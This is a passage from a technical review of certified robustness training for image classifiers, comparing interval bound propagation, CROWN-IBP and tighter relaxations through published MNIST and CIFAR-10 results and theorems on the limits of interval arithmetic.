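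Zhang and colleagues state that CROWN-IBP consistently has lower best, median and worst errors than IBP. This is true if each method uses its best κ. When both use the same κ, IBP does slightly better in two cases, both among the small MNIST networks at ε = 0.4. Its best error is 0.12 points lower when κ falls from 1 to 0, and its median error is 0.04 points lower when κ falls from 1 to 0.5.

With shorter ramp-ups and κ = 0, IBP did not converge reliably on all networks. CROWN-IBP did better at every ramp-up length.

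### An independent test of the ramp-up

Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, also found IBP sensitive. They reimplemented it in a different software library, using Gowal and colleagues' networks and published settings except where they were testing a change. IBP failed to converge for the small MNIST network at ε = 0.4 when they raised ε 2.5 times as fast, which would shorten the published ramp-up from about 17 passes over the training data to about 7.

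Morawiecki and colleagues' second example used the unchanged schedule. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, the large network's standard error quickly fell to about 20%, but its verified error stayed at 100% for more than 100 passes. The failed network in the study by Zhang and colleagues also made useful predictions while its intervals were useless. But Morawiecki and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 ramp-up lasted 150 passes, so their example shows a very slow start and not necessarily a final failure.

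They also measured the intervals inside the networks. When IBP converged, the widths in the hidden layers settled down during training, but in the failed MNIST run they did not. The researchers therefore added the squared widths of all layers to the loss,

Σ ‖u_k − l_k‖²,

where l_k and u_k are the vectors of lower and upper bounds in layer k. With this term, the verified error fell in both examples. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it was more than 20 points lower than IBP's after 100 passes, though the two methods reached comparable errors by the end of training.

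A tighter bounding method is therefore not the only way to make IBP less sensitive. Morawiecki and colleagues kept the plain interval bounds and added a training penalty on their width in every layer. Shi and colleagues later penalized relative widths.

### What each setting does

The final value of κ mainly controls the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and certified robustness. For the large IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, lowering κ_end from 0.5 to 0 reduces the verified error from 72.68% to 70.81% but raises the standard error from 49.01% to 58.43%, an increase of about five points for each point of verified error removed. Zhang and colleagues tried 11 starting values of κ for each of three final values and found that the starting value had much less effect. They recommend lowering κ from 1 to 0 as a safe first choice, and using a higher final value if clean accuracy matters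 more.

The best κ_end also depends on the test radius. Among the large IBP networks trained on MNIST with ε_train = 0.4, κ_end = 0 gives the lowest verified error at ε_test = 0.4, with 14.80% against 15.37% for κ_end = 0.5. At ε_test = 0.2, κ_end = 0.5 does better, with 4.75% against 5.46% for κ_end = 0. Better accuracy on clean images helps more at the smaller radius because mistakes on clean images make up about half of the verified error there, but less than a fifth at the larger radius.

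Gowal and colleagues showed that IBP fails on MNIST at ε = 0.4 without any ε schedule, but a longer ramp-up is not always better. Zhang and colleagues tried a ramp-up of 50 passes for IBP on MNIST with ε_train = 0.4, and the verified error was one to two points higher than with the 17 passes that Gowal and colleagues used. They had also doubled the total number of passes, increased the batch size from 100 to 256 and halved the learning rate, so the longer ramp-up may not be the cause. They found that shorter ramp-ups gave lower verified errors at small radii on MNIST, which they attribute to training stopping before the network overfits. The ramp-up a network needs also depends on the rest of the training recipe, since Shi and colleagues shortened it by changing the starting weights, normalisation and penalties.

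Overfitting also explains why it can help to train at a larger radius than the one used for testing. One medium MNIST network trained using CROWN-IBP with ε_train = ε_test = 0.1 reached a verified error of 0.01% on the training images but 5.63% on the test images. A larger ε_train makes the training boxes harder to fit this closely.

A larger ε_train can reduce verified error considerably. A rough comparison is possible because one of the eight medium networks in the stability study has the same architecture as Gowal and colleagues' medium network. With ε_train = 0.1 and κ falling from 1 to 0, none of the eight IBP networks had a verified error below 5.77% at ε_test = 0.1. With ε_train = 0.2 and the same κ, the shared architecture reached 3.21%, although its schedule was also different. Zhang and colleagues do not report the same problem on CIFAR-10, where they confirm that the original IBP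 networks had used an ε_train 10% above ε_test.

Another remedy for overfitting is ℓ1 regularisation, which adds a small multiple of the sum of all absolute weights to the loss. Zhang and colleagues tested it with CROWN-IBP on two medium MNIST networks, P and O, using a multiplier of 0.00005:

| Radius and network | Verified error on training images, without → with ℓ1 | Verified error on test images, without → with ℓ1 |
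|---|---|---|
| 0.1, network P | 0.01% → 0.98% | 5.63% → 3.60% |
| 0.1, network O | 0.05% → 1.34% | 6.02% → 4.02% |
| 0.2, network P | 1.40% → 3.73% | 6.06% → 5.48% |
| 0.2, network O | 1.54% → 4.08% | 6.64% → 5.72% |

The regularisation worsens the fit to the training images in every case but lowers the test error by about two points at the smaller radius and less than one at the larger. At ε = 0.1 it brings CROWN-IBP level with the best published result for linear relaxation, 3.67%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that linear relaxation already keeps the weights small, which protects against overfitting at small radii but limits the network at large ones.

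The effects of the number of passes and the batch size are harder to assess. The medium architecture that both research groups used allows another rough comparison, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with κ = 0. After 200 passes in batches of 128, its verified error with IBP must have been between 72.75% and 73.82%, the best and worst results in its set of models. After 3,200 passes in batches of 1,024, with ε_train 10% larger, it was 71.98%. The error was therefore between 0.8 and 1.8 points lower with sixteen times as many passes.

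Gowal and colleagues appear to report a larger benefit from longer training. They mention that 350 passes in batches of 50 gave a verified error of 71.70%, while their published result, after 3,200 passes in batches of 1,600, was 67.96%. The shorter run made about a ninth as many passes, but its smaller batches gave it 3.5 times as many weight updates. The difference in error may have little to do with the length of training.

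### The published result that needed an extra loss

The 67.96% figure comes from the slow solver, and interval bounds give 68.44% for the same network. Zhang and colleagues could not compare their method directly with this result. They learned from Gowal and colleagues that reaching 68.44% had required an extra adversarial training loss, computed on PGD attacks, whereas the published recipe contains only the ordinary loss and the interval loss. Without the extra term, IBP reached 73.52% with interval bounds and 72.91% with the solver.

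The extra loss therefore lowered the error by about five points, a larger effect than most of the settings above had. It also changes the comparison between the runs of 350 and 3,200 passes, because without it the longer run has a higher error than the shorter run's 71.70%. Either the shorter run also used the extra loss, or many small updates worked better than long training with large batches.

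The correction also weakens one of the main results originally used to support IBP. Dvijotham and several of the same researchers had earlier reported a verified error of 73.33% on CIFAR-10, at a slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255 and without an exact solver. The published IBP result was more than five points lower, but without the extra loss the difference is only 0.4 points. IBP still does better than the 78.22% published for linear relaxation at 8/255. The extra loss was an early way of combining IBP with attacks, as the leading methods now do.

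### The two methods on the same network

Zhang and colleagues trained the large network with both methods on CIFAR-10, using the same code, the same 3,200 passes and the same three κ settings. They used smaller batches than Gowal and colleagues and lowered the learning rate later, which reduced IBP's verified error from 73.52% to 72.68% for κ falling from 1 to 0.5. The results at 8/255 are:

| κ | Method | Standard error | PGD error | Verified error |
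|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | IBP | 59.41% | 68.96% | 71.22% |
| 0 | CROWN-IBP | 54.02% | 65.42% | 66.94% |
| 1 to 0.5 | IBP | 49.01% | 68.14% | 72.68% |
| 1 to 0.5 | CROWN-IBP | 45.47% | 65.74% | 69.55% |
| 1 to 0 | IBP | 58.43% | 68.73% | 70.81% |
| 1 to 0 | CROWN-IBP | 55.27% | 65.71% | 67.76% |

CROWN-IBP has lower verified error in every setting, by 3.1 to 4.3 points, and lower standard error too. At a verified error of 70%, it reduces standard error from roughly 55% to 45%.

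For two of the κ settings, the PGD errors show that the CROWN-IBP network is more robust than the IBP network, not just easier to certify. With κ = 0, the true worst-case error is at least 68.96% for the IBP network and at most 66.94% for the CROWN-IBP network. The possible ranges are also separate when κ falls from 1 to 0, but they overlap when it falls from 1 to 0.5.

Each row apparently comes from a single run, but random variation is unlikely to explain differences this large. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the best CROWN-IBP network on GPUs instead of TPUs, its verified error was 67.11%, only 0.17 points higher. CROWN-IBP did get more than twice as much computing time as IBP in this comparison. IBP might have improved somewhat with more time, but the medium network gained little when training increased from 200 to 3,200 passes, so more passes alone probably would not have closed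 the gap.

On MNIST the comparison is less even. With ε_train = 0.2, both methods used Gowal and colleagues' schedule. With ε_train = 0.4, only IBP did, while CROWN-IBP used the longer schedule that had made IBP worse. Zhang and colleagues also report what CROWN-IBP achieved on IBP's schedule. The table gives the large network's verified errors, taking the best of the three κ settings for the main results:

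| ε_train | ε_test | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CROWN-IBP on IBP's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.75% | 2.24% | 2.24% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.75% | 4.13% | 4.22% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 8.47% | 7.02% | 7.01% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.80% | 12.06% | 12.84% |

The longer schedule matters noticeably only at ε_test = 0.4, where it accounts for 0.8 points of CROWN-IBP's 2.7-point lead. CROWN-IBP still leads by two points on a schedule that Gowal and colleagues chose for IBP. The main comparison at this radius is reasonably fair, because Zhang and colleagues tried both schedules with both methods and used the better one for each.

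### What CROWN-IBP leaves to tune

CROWN-IBP makes training less sensitive, mostly by improving the results of networks on which IBP does badly. But users still have to choose the ε schedule, κ and ε_train. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, changing κ alone moves the large CROWN-IBP network's verified error by 2.6 points and its standard error by almost ten. CROWN-IBP's best results took 3,200 passes, as many as IBP's. Shi and colleagues found that it also still depends on how the network uses batch normalisation.

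CROWN-IBP also introduces β, the weight of the tighter bound. Zhang and colleagues did not tune β, but they relied on earlier results with linear relaxation to keep it at 1 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Someone working with a new dataset would have no such results and would have to try both keeping β at 1 and lowering it to 0.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, still describe tuning the learning rate, warm-up, ramp-up and weights such as κ as crucial for the best results. Their automated search optimises the starting and final values of both κ and β, along with the ratio of ε_train to ε_test. It tunes them all jointly because the best value of one often depends on the others.

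## Whether tighter bounds train better networks

CROWN-IBP starts training with a tighter bound but usually finishes with plain interval bounds. Training on interval bounds often gives a lower verified error than training on a tighter relaxation throughout. This is puzzling because a tighter bound is closer to the worst-case loss that robust training aims to reduce. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this paradox on five kinds of bound in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*.

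Three of them were IBP, CROWN, and CROWN-IBP with β fixed at 1. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between parallel lines, as Fast-Lin and the method of Wong and Kolter do. hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons but keeps the exact linear relations everywhere else. To measure tightness, the researchers certified an ordinarily trained MNIST network at 100 radii and took the area under the resulting curve, so a larger number means a tighter bound. They then trained networks with each bound and verified them with the same bound. These are their results as verified errors, at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

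| Bound | Tightness | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 26.0% | 13.2% | 71.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 43.0% | 16.3% | 80.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 2.15 | 29.5% | 24.6% | 75.7% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 35.8% | 30.2% | 77.2% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 42.7% | 29.8% | out of memory |

Training with a tighter bound does not beat IBP in any column. Some of the resulting networks are actually less robust than the IBP network, not just harder to certify. The convolutional MNIST networks trained with CROWN and CROWN-IBP have PGD errors of 15.7% and 15.5%, so their true worst-case errors are higher than the 13.2% guaranteed by interval bounds for the IBP network.

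IBP's MNIST results somewhat overstate its typical performance because they are the best of ten random seeds. The average over the seeds was 13.9% for the convolutional network and 29.3% for the fully connected one, which is level with the single CROWN-IBP run.

### Tightness depends on the network

The table compares how tight the bounds are on a network trained without bounds. The order can reverse on a network trained with interval bounds, because for a ReLU, CROWN's lower line can fall below 0 while IBP's lower bound cannot.

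This can decide whether an input gets a certificate. Take the second version of the two-neuron network, with z₁ = 1 + x₂ and z₂ = 1 − x₂, and let

m = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 2.3.

If x₂ ranges over [−1.2, 1.2], both neurons range over [−0.2, 2.2]. The smallest margin is 0 − 2.2 + 2.3 = 0.1, at x₂ = −1.2, and IBP finds this value. CROWN's lower line for the first neuron falls to −0.2, so its lower bound on m is −0.2 − 2.2 + 2.3 = −0.1 and it fails to certify the input. With these weights, CROWN gains nothing from cancellation, and the error of its lower line makes its bound looser than IBP's.

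Zhang and colleagues measured how large this reversal is in real networks. They trained a four-layer convolutional network with IBP and computed its verified error with three bounds:

| Dataset and ε | IBP | CROWN | Convex adversarial polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% |
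| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

The mismatch is just as large in reverse. CROWN certified 70.2% of the test images and interval bounds certified none on the convolutional MNIST network that Jovanović and colleagues trained with CROWN at ε = 0.3.

Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one bound is never looser than another, the best network for the tighter bound has at least as many certified images as the best network for the looser one. The theorem applies to hBox, which is never looser than IBP. Networks trained with IBP still had verified errors of 13.2% and 26.0% when checked with hBox, while networks trained with hBox reached only 16.3% and 43.0%. Better weights for hBox therefore existed, but training with hBox did not find them.

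The theorem doesn't apply to CROWN, which can be looser than IBP. When measured with CROWN, the IBP-trained convolutional network had a verified error above 50%, compared with 29.8% for the network trained with CROWN. IBP's success therefore doesn't show that CROWN training missed a better solution to its own optimization problem. Training with CROWN may favor a different and less robust kind of network.

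### Do tighter bounds restrict the weights too much?

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that linear relaxation over-regularises the network, keeping its weights too small to fit the task. They trained a small MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3 over 60 passes through the data, and tracked the norm of its second convolutional layer (the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one output). With the linear relaxation of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, the norm did not grow, and at about ε = 0.2 it began to fall slightly while the verified error climbed. With CROWN-IBP, the norm kept growing, and the verified error did not rise much as ε reached 0.3.

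These curves show one layer of one small network, and the weights could also stay small because training is failing for another reason. It is also unclear why a tighter bound should restrict the weights more, since interval widths depend directly on the weights' absolute values. One possible reason is that the interval rule gives the exact range of a single ReLU however wide its input is, whereas the lines that linear relaxation uses to bound an unstable ReLU leave a gap that grows with the input's width. Training with IBP can remove slack by removing cancellation, even if the weights stay large. Training with linear relaxation also has to narrow the inputs of unstable neurons or make those neurons stable.

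Zhang and colleagues' other conjecture concerns optimisation. They describe IBP as training an augmented ReLU network that is friendly to optimisers. To see what this means, split the weight matrix W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻. The interval rule for an affine layer becomes

l' = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, u' = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

and the ReLU then acts on each end point separately. This is an ordinary ReLU network with the same depth and twice the width, whose inputs are the two ends of every pixel's range. Techniques that work for ordinary networks should therefore work here as well. Linear relaxation has a more complicated form, because the slope u/(u − l) of the upper line depends on the weights of all earlier layers.

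### Smoothness of the loss

In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (2021), Lee, Lee and colleagues examined the optimisation problem by training networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with IBP, CROWN-IBP at β = 1, and the convex adversarial polytope. The tighter bounds gave lower losses at the start, 1.20 for CROWN-IBP and 0.85 for the polytope, compared with 1.64 for IBP. But IBP ended with the lowest verified error, 73.19%, compared with 75.82% for CROWN-IBP and 73.91% for the polytope.

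During the ramp-up, they measured how much the loss varied along the direction of each training step and how much its gradient changed from one step to the next. IBP's loss varied little throughout. The polytope's gradients were unstable early on, and CROWN-IBP's were unstable in the middle of the ramp-up. Unstable gradients make training harder because a gradient that changes quickly is a poor guide to the effect of a whole step.

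Their theoretical explanation starts from the final linear bound g·x + c that a relaxation produces. They prove an upper limit on how much the loss gradient can change between two nearby sets of weights. The limit contains terms for how g depends on the weights, and these vanish for IBP, whose final bound is a constant (g = 0). However, a higher limit doesn't prove that the gradient changes more. The proof also assumes that c varies smoothly with the weights. Jovanović and colleagues object that the bounds of CROWN, CROWN-IBP and hBox can jump, which violates the theorem's continuity assumptions.

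Lee and colleagues tested their idea with a new method. Like CROWN-IBP, it uses interval bounds for the inner layers, but it chooses the slopes of the lower ReLU lines with one gradient step that tightens the final bound. Most slopes end up at 0, which also makes the loss smoother. The table shows verified errors, with a shallow network for CIFAR-10:

| Dataset and ε_test | IBP | CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | Convex adversarial polytope | New method |
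|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.52% | 2.10% | 3.19% | 2.36% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.45% | 16.28% | 47.85% | 9.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.39% | 50.15% | 48.50% | 49.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 62.80% | 64.47% | 61.88% | 61.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 6/255 | 68.79% | 71.04% | 69.03% | 66.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.95% | 75.37% | 73.02% | 69.70% |

The new method beats IBP at every radius in the table, so a tighter bound can train a better network even when ε is large. Setting all the lower slopes to 0 gave a smooth loss but a looser bound and worse results, so smoothness alone is not enough. Since the new method is both smoother and tighter than CROWN-IBP, its success doesn't show how much each property contributes.

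### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues trace the difficulty to two properties of the relaxations, continuity and sensitivity. A relaxation is continuous if small changes in the weights never make its bounds jump. They show that CROWN fails this condition using the lower bound of ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x ranges over [−1, 1] and w is a single weight. When w is between −1 and 0, CROWN uses a lower line of slope 0 and the bound is 1. As soon as w is positive, the slope switches to 1 and the bound drops to w, which is just above 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump, so a training step can cross it and make the loss much worse.

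hBox jumps when a neuron becomes stable. Suppose the network subtracts ReLU(x + w) from an identical copy of itself, so that the true result is always 0. While the neurons are unstable, hBox bounds them separately and gets a lower bound of −1 − w, which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons are always on, hBox cancels them exactly, and the bound jumps to 0. IBP never jumps, and neither does DeepZ, whose two parallel lines merge smoothly into the exact ReLU as a neuron becomes stable.

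Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by δ in the gradient direction and write the output bound as a ratio of polynomials in δ. The sensitivity is the highest degree that can appear. It is 1 for IBP and hBox, so their bounds are made of straight pieces. For DeepZ and CROWN, the degree can reach

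2 · 3^B · M^(B+1),

where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is the number of hidden layers after the first. For CROWN-IBP it is on the order of M^(B+1). With M = 400 and B = 3, the formula for DeepZ and CROWN gives about 1.4 trillion. This is a worst-case limit, and a real bound may behave much more simply, but high-degree functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

IBP is the only one of the five that is both continuous and insensitive. hBox is discontinuous, DeepZ is sensitive, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP are discontinuous and sensitive. These properties are consistent with IBP ranking first but explain little of the order among the others. CROWN does about as well as DeepZ on the convolutional MNIST network, although it has both faults and DeepZ has only one.

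The researchers also tested the effect of jumps more directly by deliberately loosening IBP's bounds. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount ω at each end before each ReLU, which added no jumps. Another widened the intervals by an amount that varied between 0 and ω in a sawtooth pattern, which gave tighter bounds than the first version but added jumps. With ω = 2, the first version's verified error on MNIST was 26.6%. The sawtooth version's was 21.7% with the fewest jumps, 32.0% with a hundred times as many, and 88.7% with a thousand times as many. The last figure is about what a network gets by predicting the same digit for every image. Jumps can therefore outweigh the benefit of a tighter bound, although the experiment doesn't show whether CROWN has enough of them to do so.

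The results for different learning rates suggest that hBox and CROWN have different problems. On the convolutional MNIST network, hBox had a verified error of 14.1% at half the usual learning rate and 31.0% at double, whereas IBP went only from 13.4% to 14.3%. We would expect this if large steps carry hBox across its jumps. CROWN's verified error stayed between 29.4% and 32.9% whatever the starting weights, learning rate, optimiser or type of weight penalty. This consistency may mean that CROWN's training objective limits the result, though training could also run into the same kind of obstacle every time.

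Jovanović and colleagues also looked for a better relaxation by changing the lines that bound the ReLU from above and below. Removing jumps often loosened the bound or introduced new jumps, and none of their variants beat IBP.

### Small radii

The paradox mostly disappears when ε is small. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Zhang and colleagues reached a verified error of 46.03% using CROWN-IBP with β kept at 1, compared with 55.21% for IBP at the same κ. Standard error was also lower, at 28.48% compared with 38.54%. They verified each network with its own bound, but a better verifier could not reverse the result, because the IBP network's PGD error of 49.72% is already higher than CROWN-IBP's verified error.

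CROWN-IBP does worse at this radius when it moves to interval bounds during training. Lee and colleagues measured a verified error of 46.22% when β stayed at 1 and 52.26% when it fell to 0. At 8/255 the order reverses. Lee and colleagues measured 73.34% with β = 1, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 66.94% with β falling to 0. This comparison is less direct because it combines results from two papers, but the difference is large.

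The number of unstable neurons may explain why the radius matters so much. A smaller box leaves more neurons always on or always off, and CROWN treats those exactly. This reduces the error of the lines, the number of places where the bound can jump, the effective sensitivity, and any pressure to shrink the weights. Every explanation so far therefore predicts that tighter bounds do better at small radii, so their success there isn't evidence for one over another.

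### Smoothing the loss

If tight bounds fail because the loss is hard to optimise, smoothing the loss should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tried this by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to them,

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + η)],

where θ stands for all the weights and η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They prove that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable even if the original jumps. The noise has to be the right size, since too little leaves the bad local minima in place and too much flattens the good ones as well.

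Their first algorithm, PGPE, estimates the gradient of this average without differentiating the bound. It adds a random change to the weights, subtracts the same change from them, and compares the two losses. After doing this for many random changes, it moves the weights in the directions that lowered the loss. The researchers tested it on networks with only about 5,000 to 7,000 weights, and checked every network with the same exact verifier, so no training method had the advantage of being verified with its own bound. The table gives the verified errors:

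| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary gradient | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, ordinary gradient | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 8.77% | 12.98% | 9.96% | 8.47% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 22.77% | 26.00% | 33.31% | 25.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 62.31% | 65.91% | 63.28% | 61.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 74.28% | 78.25% | 77.03% | 77.81% |

With ordinary gradients, IBP performs best in every row. When both use smoothing, CROWN does better than IBP in every row, but it beats IBP trained with ordinary gradients only at the two small radii. At 8/255, smoothing makes CROWN slightly worse.

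The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the smoothed runs began from networks trained on PGD attacks, while the ordinary runs began from IBP initialisation. Interval bounds are usually very loose on attack-trained networks, so this starting point probably puts IBP at a disadvantage. At the two small radii, the smoothed runs also had no ramp-up, which IBP depends on more than CROWN does.

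PGPE is too slow for larger networks. The other algorithm, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights, which only doubles the computation per step. But these gradients contain no information about the height of a jump, so RGS doesn't truly smooth a discontinuous loss, as Balauca and colleagues acknowledge. Any benefit probably comes from averaging gradients that change quickly.

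On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, training with IBP gave a verified error of 54.64%, compared with 46.84% for CROWN and 45.09% for CROWN with RGS. Most of the improvement over IBP therefore came from CROWN's tighter bound rather than the smoothing. MTL-IBP, which combines interval bounds with attacks, reached 46.19% on the same network.

The smoothed CROWN run took about 350 GPU-hours, compared with one hour for IBP and just over three for MTL-IBP on the same type of GPU. The faster methods can therefore train larger networks. MTL-IBP reached 36.76% with a seven-layer network that required too much computation for CROWN, while the best smoothed CROWN network, a wider five-layer one, reached 40.66%. CROWN's computational demands may be one reason the leading methods still rely on IBP.

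The starting weights mattered more at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a five-layer network trained on CROWN with RGS had a verified error of 74.75%, against 70.88% for IBP. When Balauca and colleagues started the CROWN run from the IBP-trained weights, its error fell to 70.75%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the same procedure lowered IBP's error from 12.29% to 11.31%. CROWN-IBP uses the opposite order. The gains may come partly from the extra training, since no comparison run continued with IBP for the same time.

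Balauca and colleagues suggest that CROWN regularises too little at large radii to make a network certifiable, whereas Zhang and colleagues believe linear relaxation regularises too much. Clean accuracy gives some support to Balauca and colleagues. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, their five-layer network trained with CROWN and RGS had a higher verified error than the IBP network but a lower error on clean images, 4.21% against 5.05%. If too much regularisation had kept its weights small, the network would be expected to do worse on clean images too.

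### What would decide between the explanations

The training loss could show whether CROWN training fails because of the optimiser or because of the loss it minimises. At 8/255, changing only the starting weights lowered the verified error of CROWN training by four percentage points. If the better network also has a lower CROWN loss on the training images, the optimiser failed to find good weights from the usual starting point. If its CROWN loss is no lower, the loss is a poor measure of robustness at this radius, and a better optimiser would not help. Balauca and colleagues report the two networks' error rates but not their CROWN losses.

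One could test for over-regularisation by training wider networks with the same bound. If a lack of capacity is the problem, extra width should help CROWN more than IBP and also lower CROWN's error on the training images.

Separating the effects of jumps and sensitivity requires relaxations that have only one of the two faults. hBox has jumps but low sensitivity, and smoothing with PGPE lowered its verified error on MNIST at ε = 0.3 from 42.14% to 29.48%, a larger gain than CROWN's. This suggests that jumps harm training, although the smoothed run again had the advantage of starting from an attack-trained network. DeepZ would allow the opposite test because it is sensitive but has no jumps. If smoothing helped DeepZ as much, with the same starting weights and schedule for the smoothed and unsmoothed runs, jumps could not be the whole explanation.

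## What fitting a network to intervals costs

IBP depends on the network adapting to interval bounds. Theorems show that for any continuous function, some network can fit these bounds almost perfectly, but no ReLU network can fit them perfectly for even three points on a line. In practice, networks trained with IBP have lost a great deal of accuracy.

### What the theorems allow

The existence theorem of Baader and colleagues guarantees that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded set and any tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of f's true range on every box. The proof constructs the network by cutting the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and giving each slice a subnetwork that outputs 0 where f is well below the slice and 1 where f is well above it. Each subnetwork is a sum of bump functions, capped at 1. A bump equals 1 on one rectangle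 of a fine grid and falls to 0 before it reaches the next grid points. If f is well above the slice throughout a box, at least one bump equals 1 on the whole box, and the cap makes the interval exactly [1, 1]. If f is well below the slice throughout the box, every bump is 0 there. Otherwise, the interval stays within [0, 1], so a slice can't add more error than its own height. At most two slices near each end of f's range on the box add any error, so each end of the interval is within δ of the corresponding end of that range.

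Baader and colleagues conclude that for any trained network we are satisfied with, there is another that is about as accurate and that intervals can certify about as well as an exact verifier could certify the original. If training doesn't find it, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. But we don't know how large the network would have to be. The construction picks its bumps from all the rectangles on the grid, and with only ten grid cells per pixel, a 28 × 28 image has more than 10^1,300 such rectangles. Another construction might need far fewer bumps. The proof also uses the value of f at every possible image, whereas training has only a finite set of examples.

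*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) cites a proof that translating arbitrary networks into a form suited to intervals is NP-hard. The paper itself proves limits that no translation can overcome. One example uses the points −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one labelled positive and the other two negative. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at all three for every radius below 1. The paper proves that no feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, lets interval analysis certify all three points at every such radius.

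The proof first uses continuity to show that a network meeting the requirement must output 0 at −1 and 1, where its sign changes. A more general theorem in the same paper shows that if a ReLU network gives the same output at several points, the bounds from interval analysis include that output for some box strictly inside the one the points span. Here, the box is an interval [a, b] strictly between −1 and 1, and the bounds computed for it include 0. Any radius below 1 that is large enough to cover a and b therefore fails at the middle point.

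A network with two neurons shows how little this rules out. The function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

equals 1 − |x|, and it classifies all three points robustly at every radius below 1. On the box [−c, c], each ReLU ranges over [0, c], so the interval lower bound is 1 − 2c, and IBP certifies the middle point only for radii below 0.5. Now take

f(x) = 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10·ReLU(−x − 0.9).

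Both ReLUs are off between −0.9 and 0.9, so the bounds there are exact. Beyond 0.9 the lower bound is 1 − 20(c − 0.9), which stays positive up to c = 0.95. IBP certifies the outer points at every radius below 1. Moving the two kinks closer to ±1 and making the slopes steeper shrinks the uncertified range further but never eliminates it.

So for any single radius below 1, some network lets IBP certify all three points. This becomes impossible only when one network has to work at every radius up to the boundary, where its output approaches 0 and the existence theorem's tolerance δ is no longer small compared with that output. Mirman and colleagues present their result as explaining why certified accuracy is so far below ordinary accuracy. But benchmarks use a fixed radius, which is a much weaker requirement as long as images of different classes are more than 2ε apart.

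The theorem for networks with one hidden layer applies at a fixed radius. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly +1 or −1 at each. For any radius α between 0 and 1, intervals cannot certify such a network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, however many neurons it has. This rules out 9 or more points at α = 0.5 and 25 or more at α = 0.1. A neuron that switches on as x increases stays on at every later point and keeps widening the interval there. The alternating labels require the slope to keep changing, so the accumulated width exceeds the margin by one end of the row.

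Mirman and colleagues construct a network with one hidden layer that is robust on these points, although interval arithmetic cannot prove it. They cite earlier work showing that two hidden layers are enough for interval-certified approximation. Their theorems require an activation that never decreases. With an absolute-value activation, interval arithmetic bounds 1 − |x| exactly, but in preliminary experiments such activations made neither training nor certification easier.

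### How tight trained networks become

To study the networks that training actually finds, Mao and colleagues use the ratio of the true output radius to the interval radius, which they call propagation tightness. For a linear network with L layers, it is

τ = (|W_L ⋯ W₁| ε) / (|W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε),

with a separate ratio for each output. A value of 1 means that the interval is exact, and a value of 0.01 means that it is a hundred times too wide. Computing the true radius of a ReLU network is intractable, so they take the ratio for a vanishingly small box in which no neuron switches on or off. The network is linear there, and the inactive neurons drop out of the formula. On a small MNIST network, this approximation differed from the exact ratio by at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05, and by 2.2% at 0.1.

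Perfect tightness severely restricts a network whose weights are all non-zero. If such a network has two linear layers and computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, its intervals are exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. The sign of a path through one hidden neuron is the product of the signs of its two weights. Four paths through that neuron link the two inputs to the two outputs, and the product of their signs is always positive because each weight appears twice. But the function needs three positive signs and one negative, whose product is negative, so no such network has exact intervals. In a network with d inputs and d outputs, the same argument leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs free, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10.

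Setting weights to zero can prevent cancellation between paths. If each hidden neuron receives only one input and each input feeds only one neuron, there is a single path from any input to any output. However, a network that keeps its inputs separate this way needs more neurons to carry the same information.

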